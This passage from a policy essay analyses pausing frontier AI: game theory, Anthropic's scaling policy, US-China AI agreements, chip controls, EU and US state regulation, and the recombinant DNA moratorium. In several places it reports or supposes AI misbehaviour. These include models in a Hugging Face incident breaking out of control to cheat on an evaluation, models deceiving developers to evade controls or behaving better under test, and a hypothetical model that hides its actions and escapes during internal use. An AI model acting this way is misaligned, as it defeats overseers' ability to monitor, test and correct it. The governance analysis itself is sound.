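The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe, citing the open letters of 2023, the Bletchley summit and the network of government AI safety institutes that followed. But in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level in the US. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Their affiliation does not affect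 the paper's algebra, but it is a reason to be cautious about its optimistic reading of the trend.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that a global pause cannot work because every major state would have a strong incentive to defect, and because nobody could enforce the agreement against a large country even if violations were easy to detect. The first claim is true in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt. The second is harder to answer. The group once tried to set up a neutral international body to attribute cyberattacks, and found that deciding what to do was easier than getting rival states to commit to it.

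Dividing a pause into short stages is a partial answer. Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that parties who cannot enforce a large promise can exchange a series of small ones. Two countries might pause for 30 days, inspect each other, and extend the pause only if both had complied. A country that cheated would gain about a month and lose the other side's cooperation. This approach fails if a month could decide the race, which is more likely once AI does most of the research.

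### What Anthropic has promised

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. This is a prediction about its own behaviour, not a binding promise, and it depends on verification systems that do not exist yet. The company said a credible pause would need rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it did not propose any.

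A company in a stag hunt would make such a statement sincerely, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have a reason to make it, because it gains whenever its rivals stop. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, without waiting for other companies to do so. That is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, but it would make it harder for Anthropic to cheat on one later.

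In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the company's earlier promise to pause with commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
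| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic would also judge for itself which situation it was in, and it says it will often lack the information to be sure. By July it had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times, though the contents page of that month's version still lists the appendix on competitors.

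Anthropic says it made the change because, if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company could slow development without regulators' help.

However, companies sometimes copy a rival's unilateral steps. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, and that some companies later added filters like its own against biological weapons. Companies could take these measures without giving up a major model, and nobody has tested whether rivals would follow a company that did give one up.

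The number of companies makes coordination harder. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, counts OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta as Anthropic's relevant competitors. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each would stop, and their decisions were independent, it could be only 66% sure that all four would. In the two-state model, that would be enough at *C* = 3 but not at *C* = 2. One determined holdout could spoil the agreement, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that "Elon Musk would never slow down."

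Companies may also be closer to a prisoner's dilemma than states are, because much of the damage from a serious accident would fall on other people. A law can change this by penalizing companies that defect. At *C* = 1, a state that breaks a mutual pause gains only 7% of the value of winning. If companies faced similar incentives, any penalty larger than that would make the pause stable, provided violators were certain to be punished. If inspectors caught only half of the violators, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

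### Regulatory capture and antitrust

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or company gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda", which the company denies. Nolan points out that the June statement came a week after Anthropic filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, and soon after investors valued the company at $965 billion.

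One version of the accusation is that complicated rules keep small companies out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Anthropic can afford compliance staff and a ten-person start-up can't. This would be a serious objection to rules for every AI developer, but Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The objection will become stronger if training gets cheap enough for start-ups to build models that the rules cover.

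The other version is that a pause protects whoever is ahead. The game theory supports this, since a leader would prefer a mutual pause with much less fear of catastrophe than a laggard would need. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a test of sincerity in which the laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard, who does not want a slowdown, said that the frontier would then stop advancing. That seems wrong, because the laboratory in second place could use the best model to build a better one. But the proposal shows how a slowdown could require the leader to give something up.

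A rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public, so the company's motive does not settle whether the rule is justified, but it does make the details important. A pause that froze every company's position would favour Anthropic much more than Amodei's later proposal for a waiting period would. The waiting period would disadvantage a company most when its newest model is much better at research than its last one.

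Companies that wanted to stop together would also have to contend with US antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the society's ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected the public from unsafe work. A private agreement to delay the next generation of models could face a similar challenge.

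Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support, though he does not mention antitrust by name. Companies may lobby together for a law that makes them all stop, and they would not need a private agreement to obey it. The Defense Production Act also allows the president to approve some voluntary agreements between companies, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Antitrust law is therefore a good reason to involve the government, but it does not justify doing nothing, because each company remains free to slow down on its own.

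### How long could the US slow down alone?

If China did not take part, the US could keep its lead only by ending its slowdown before Chinese developers caught up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

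The time available is roughly the gap divided by the difference between the two countries' speeds. If the US halted and China kept its pace, China would close a three-month gap in three months. If the US continued at half speed, this would take six months. The last column assumes that China can progress only half as fast as before, for example because it has fewer chips.

| US speed | 3-month gap | 6½-month gap | 3-month gap, China at half speed |
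|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 3 months | 6½ months | 6 months |
| Half | 6 months | 13 months | Never |
| Three quarters | 12 months | 26 months | Never |

A waiting period would use up the lead more slowly than a halt would. In the earlier example, a 75-day wait made 100 days of research take 125, so research ran at four fifths of its original speed. At that rate, a three-month lead would last 15 months.

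These estimates may understate the American lead. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is probably longer than it appears. Chinese developers may also slow down as they approach the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes their strategy as "fast follow", and it is harder to follow a competitor who has stopped. But benchmark scores might miss Chinese strengths. According to the same essay, China is most likely to dominate in applying AI, for example in manufacturing, where a pause in American training would not protect the US.

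The US could therefore halt completely on its own for a few months, perhaps longer, before it lost its lead. Even a halt that short might be useful, because in Bostrom's example the most productive phase of safety research lasts about four months. But a halt of a year or more would require either Chinese participation or a much larger US lead.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments had discussed AI risk before 2026. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. In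 New York, officials had already discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

Both sides put this much in writing, and their texts nearly match. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would happen "by November 2026" and China's State Council as saying "in November 2026". But the two sides used different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the State Council's text and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) kept calling it AI.

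Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government mentions inspections, a slowdown or a limit on training in its account of the dialogue and the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).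 Udinmwen reported that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

This agreement would not slow the training of any model, even if both countries kept it perfectly. But an incident channel could help with a later pause. If an American model escaped its developer's control and Chinese officials learned the details quickly, they might raise their estimate of the danger, and in a stag hunt, cooperation is easier when each side knows the other is worried.

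Roussel and colleagues cite an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which competitors who know too much about each other's progress cut more corners on safety. Sharing information about accidents is therefore safer than sharing how close each country is to superintelligence.

### Do chip controls buy time or harm trust?

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of these controls. Chip controls and caution support each other if that lead gives the US time to slow down without being overtaken.

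Some recent evidence supports this. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, but a US rule began to restrict this on 19 November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times that month, cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. If Chinese progress as a whole slowed that much, a three-month American lead would survive a six-month halt, as in the last column of the table. But one company's expectations are weak evidence, and less frequent releases could each bring bigger improvements.

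The Washington Examiner replies that the controls have not secured a lasting American advantage. A three-month gap after four years of controls gives that argument some support, though nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. The controls also give China more reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, a treaty would be harder to verify, because inspectors could no longer track most of the world's AI chips through a few foreign suppliers.

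The political objection is that controls make cooperation less likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington's zero-sum view of AI raises the risk of conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan. The Internet Governance Project worries that Anthropic's warnings encourage American officials to see AI as a weapon in that competition. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if controls raised the US chance of winning from 50% to 80%, the US would find it easier to stop, but China would have more reason to cheat, and the *C* needed for China to keep to a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 3.1.

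Whether controls help therefore depends on how the US uses the time. If it races further ahead, China has little reason to believe that a later offer to pause is sincere. If it also slows down, and offers to relax the controls in return for inspections, China would gain something from an agreement that it could not get by racing. But relaxing the controls would be hard to reverse, because China would keep the chips it had bought even if it later expelled the inspectors.

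## What can standing institutions do, and where do they fall short?

Any agreement between companies or countries to slow AI down needs somebody to judge the tests, receive accident reports and punish violators. Governments have already set up several bodies that do parts of this work for frontier models. Most can only gather information. A few can fine a company or take a released model off the market, but none has clear power to stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally.

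| Function | Example | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | UN scientific panel on AI | Created in August 2025 |
| Testing models | British and American government institutes | Operating, with companies taking part voluntarily |
| Disclosure and incident reports | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| Disclosure and incident reports | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
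| Auditing | Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Withdrawing a model | EU AI Act | Powers in force since 2 August 2026 |
| Blocking a release | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Not law |
| International inspection | An AI agency modelled on the atomic energy agency | Not created |

### Assessing evidence and testing models

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and the summary must not prescribe policy. A panel like this is most useful when governments distrust the companies' account of a danger, or each other's, because it gives them a shared description to argue from. But the panel does not test models, and a yearly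 review of published research will mostly describe models that developers have already replaced.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models itself. In two years it evaluated more than 30 models and found a way around the safeguards of every system it tried to break (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). It started with no legal powers, so it had to rely on developers' consent.

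The American counterpart has had three names in three years. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a division of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government has since renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026 the center signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that these cover tests before and after release, and that developers may provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing such versions matters because safeguards can hide what a model can do, and attackers may get past them.

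In June an executive order directed federal agencies to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) calls the order formally voluntary but says it went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what a model had to do to pass. As long as testing is voluntary, a developer can release a model despite a bad result.

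### Disclosure and audits

State laws do impose duties on developers, though mostly for documentation. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours, and its fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

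The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a federal definition that closely resembles California's. It covers stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), catastrophic harm, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that the Hugging Face incident met none of these conditions, because no one was physically hurt and the models broke out to cheat on an evaluation. A definition that leaves such a case in doubt should be reconsidered.

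A disclosure law requires a company to publish its promises, and an audit checks whether it keeps them. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). If a company releases a major model every three months, four will come out between audits. Yearly audits are therefore better at catching bad habits, such as skipping tests before a deadline, than a particular bad model.

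### Blocking or withdrawing a model

The EU has the strongest powers that any Western government has written specifically for general-purpose models. The European Commission exercises them through its AI Office, and they increase in severity. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model, appoint outside experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. *Article 93* lets it tell a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

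Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

So far the Commission has used only its milder enforcement powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced, which ones affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

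The EU does not license AI models, so a company can release one without prior approval. China comes closer to licensing. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content, and the rules exempt systems that are not offered to the public. A government can therefore require approval before release, but China's rules do little about a model that escapes control inside a laboratory.

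Anthropic's framework shows what an American power to block releases might look like. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would hire an independent evaluator, who would see the company's unredacted risk reports and its most capable models. An agency could then act in four situations:

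- The company has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. One optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. That would limit political abuse, but it could leave the government's experts powerless if they thought a model was dangerous and the evaluator chosen by the company did not.

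Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a rival proposal under which the evaluator could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, found that most of what OpenAI's regime needed to work did not exist yet, including the institutions to assess models. It added that policymakers would have to build much of this themselves.

The US government has shown that it can take a model offline without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the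 order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Fable was back online by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government had acted three days after the models' launch, faster than any AI law in the table would have allowed. But it used a power meant for exports, and customers had no published standard for predicting when the service would return.

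### Proposals for an international agency

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023). It would oversee AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. Its staff could inspect systems, require audits, and restrict how companies deployed and secured their models.

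The comparison is useful partly because the IAEA's powers are limited. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, cameras and seals. If the agency finds a violation, it cannot force the government to stop. Its board reports the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Those members include the US and China, the countries an AI agency would most need to restrain. An AI agency would also have to inspect chips, and it is harder to establish how a chip is being used than whether uranium is present.

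*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposes a less intrusive approach in which an international body would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the body would check whether it did so properly. Certified countries could then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified ones. This arrangement would avoid sending foreign inspectors into private laboratories, but it depends on large economies being willing to restrict trade with each other.

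The bodies that exist or have government backing are more modest. The EU, the US, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to a network that develops shared testing methods, which could spare companies repeating similar tests in each country. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot compel them to act.

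### One dangerous model, from training to release

Suppose a large Californian company starts training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2027. The model turns out to be excellent at breaking into computer systems, and it sometimes hides what it is doing. The company plans to sell it in the US and Europe.

The European Commission would probably hear about the model first. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, while no US federal law would require the company to tell the US government. The Commission would learn from the notice that a large model was coming, but not that it was dangerous, since nobody would know that yet. It could ask for documents, but it has no clear power to stop a training run in California.

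Suppose the company finishes the model in April and starts using it for internal research. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see from internal use, normally every three months. If the company had just sent one, the next would not be due until July. By then, the model might have helped build its successor or broken into another company's systems. A worried employee could warn the state sooner, and the law would protect that person from retaliation, but the office could not order the company to switch the model off.

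Before release, the company might let the American and British institutes test the model. They could discover its hacking ability and urge the company to delay the release, but they could not require it to. When the company released the model, SB 53 would require a public report on its risks, and New York and California could impose fines if the company lied or failed to report an incident. California could also fine the company for breaking its own safety framework, but neither the report nor the fines would take the model off the market.

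| Stage | Who is likely to know | What they could order |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The European Commission | Documents |
| Internal use | California, after a delay | Nothing that stops the use |
| Testing before release | The institutes, if invited | Nothing |
| Public release | Everyone | Withdrawal from the EU market, or a US export-control order |
| Copies of the weights spread | Perhaps nobody at first | Nothing that reaches every copy |

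By the time anyone can order a withdrawal, the model has been in use inside the company for months, possibly with access to the systems it would need to escape. Amodei's November proposal would address this delay by requiring a risk assessment when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. Parekh thinks two other parts of the proposal, the power to block training runs and the capability thresholds, together amount to "something close to a license to train".

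### Slow laws and second-hand information

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could first enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. If the compute used to train frontier language models grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it rose about 5,000-fold in that time. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them. The EU then postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these will now apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

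Once a law is in force, officials can act much faster. The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began. A legislature can also write general duties and leave an agency to update the details. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. Enforcement can still be slow. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, the Commission opened cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year, according to Christoph.

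Even a fast regulator is limited if it gets most of its information from the companies it regulates. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. An open letter to EU leaders in November argued that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' declarations about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results. An honest company could still mislead officials by accident, because a model may behave better when it detects a test.

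Regulators can reduce this dependence with whistleblowers, surprise requests for data, and outside evaluators who work inside the company, which the White House accord also encourages. Fines have to be large enough to make lying unprofitable. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion. If hiding a test result saved that company $100 million by avoiding delays, New York's fine would not deter it even if investigators were certain to find out.

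### Capture and scarce staff

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign laws up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding American bills failed while modest ones that matched industry practice passed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In negotiations, New York's governor got that ban removed and the maximum fine for a first violation cut from $10 million to $1 million.

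This looks like capture, but it could also be caution. Legislators who know little about a new technology may sensibly start with practices that companies have already shown to be workable. Caution, unlike capture, would lead legislators to strengthen these modest laws as evidence accumulates, and Illinois's audit requirement is one sign that this is happening.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI companies police themselves and points out that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models. Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that other AI leaders endorsed the proposal. Karpf's objection applies more strongly to this body. It would have plenty of expertise, but the public would have reason to doubt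 its verdicts unless people from outside the industry controlled it.

Auditors can be captured too. A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator will be tempted to pick a lenient one, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Its framework suggests that an agency rate evaluators and randomly assign the good ones to companies, with their fees paid from a common fund. An evaluator's income would then not depend on the client's approval. This arrangement would be worth adding to Illinois's law before the audits begin.

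Politicians can capture a regulator as easily as companies can. PBS News reports that officials at CAISSI, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If political staff see test results first, a company that has quarrelled with the president, as Anthropic has, may wonder whether it will be treated fairly. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

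Both governments also lack staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes CAISI as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has 145 employees, but only 38 are in its safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

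These numbers are low but not hopeless, because there are few frontier developers. If five companies each released four major models a year, the 38 people in the safety team could spend almost two person-years on each model, provided they did nothing else. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Finding people with the right skills is probably harder than finding enough people. Governments compete for engineers with companies that can pay far more, and Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

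### Borders and repeal

The AI Office can have a model withdrawn from the European market, but it cannot stop people in California from using it. European regulators still have some influence abroad because American companies want European customers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta has not, and Soares reports that Elon Musk's X signed only its safety and security chapter.

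This influence has political limits. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. The Commission can expect similar pressure if it ever orders an American company to withdraw its best model. Member states have also been slow, and by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for AI supervision, although the deadline was August 2025. That delay mostly affects rules for particular uses of AI, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models itself.

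A later government can also undo an institution. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The order had lasted less than 15 months, which is less time than Anthropic's voluntary promise to pause lasted. Its revocation meant the US government lost the early notice of training runs that the EU now gets.

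The testing institute outlived the order, though with a changed name and mission. Staff, contracts and working relationships with companies are harder to abolish than a reporting rule. A statute would protect them better, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee advanced a bill in June to establish the institute in law. But a committee vote is only an early step, and an institute established by statute can still have weak leaders or no money.

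The president cannot cancel state laws alone, but Congress can override them. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reports that Trump urged Congress to override them, and that Anthropic objected unless a rigorous federal law replaced them. Amodei now wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. Companies would then have to follow several sets of rules, but a single vote in Congress could not remove all of them.

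### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem behind many of these weaknesses in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, regulators can still change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

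Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic supported transparency rules but was wary of detailed safety requirements, because it expected legislators to guess wrong about which tests would matter. He says Anthropic's own voluntary policy had already shown that a company with a fixed list of requirements may spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own list, but a legislature may take years to change one set in law.

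The June export order showed how soon a model can become difficult to withdraw. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when the government acted, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig was already telling companies to look for it in their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents. A model that hospitals and banks had used for three years would be much harder to withdraw, even if regulators had better evidence against it.

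AI is easier to control than many older technologies when it runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off for every customer at once, whereas a car maker has to recall millions of vehicles. But a developer who publishes a model's weights can lose control of it on the first day, before anyone has learned much about the harm. The dilemma is therefore mild for a hosted model in its first weeks and severe for a downloadable one.

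Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people could correct once they had learned more, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Legislators can follow this advice by deciding in advance who may halt a model, what evidence that person needs, how long the halt can last and who hears the appeal. Officials would then use these powers once they learned that a particular model was dangerous. The EU did roughly this in 2024, when it wrote the power to withdraw models into the AI Act before anyone had built the models it may apply to.

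The American order of June 2026 is the best evidence both for preparing such powers and for being wary of them. It shows that a government with a suitable power can act within days. But the government was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, the company it targeted, and Bove notes that investors now have to consider the risk that officials could turn off the company's models whenever they see fit. For emergencies, Anthropic's framework suggests letting an agency impose a temporary order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could still act quickly, but it would be harder to use the power as a punishment.

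Powers prepared in advance also need working equipment. After the Hugging Face incident, US lawmakers proposed that developers introduce a way to suspend or shut down their models in the face of severe risks. Developers would be sensible to practise using it, since a company that has never switched off a major model may not know which of its own systems depend on that model.

These powers would still come too late for some dangers. An order to withdraw a model from the market can't stop it from escaping while the company is still using it internally, and a quarterly summary may reach officials after the escape. To act in time, officials would need to know what the model was doing that week and have the authority to interrupt the company's research. Legislators have been more reluctant to grant that authority than any other, partly because it would be used to halt work on a product that had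 not yet harmed anyone.

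## What happened when earlier technologies met warnings, moratoria and institutions?

Scientists and governments have occasionally stopped work that had not yet harmed anyone, but more often they have stopped it after the harm began. People who debate pausing AI usually cite four cases: recombinant DNA, nuclear tests, ozone-depleting chemicals, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Some of these halts led to rules that lasted for decades, while others expired or broke down.

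### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They called the result recombinant DNA. To copy it, they usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria. Some biologists feared that a modified strain could escape and spread antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer-causing viruses.

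In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a warning in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group admitted relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also proposed a plan for the halt. They asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

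The meeting took place seven months later at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, including 51 from institutions outside the United States and 21 journalists. Working groups had drafted proposals in advance. On the last day the participants debated a statement section by section and voted by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead if each experiment had suitable containment. This included physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as the safer bacteria that participants had already started to design in unscheduled workshops.

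The NIH turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required stricter containment for riskier experiments and prohibited a few kinds outright. They bound only institutions that took NIH money, though companies largely followed them too. Some people objected to letting scientists settle the matter among themselves, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months while a panel of residents reviewed them.

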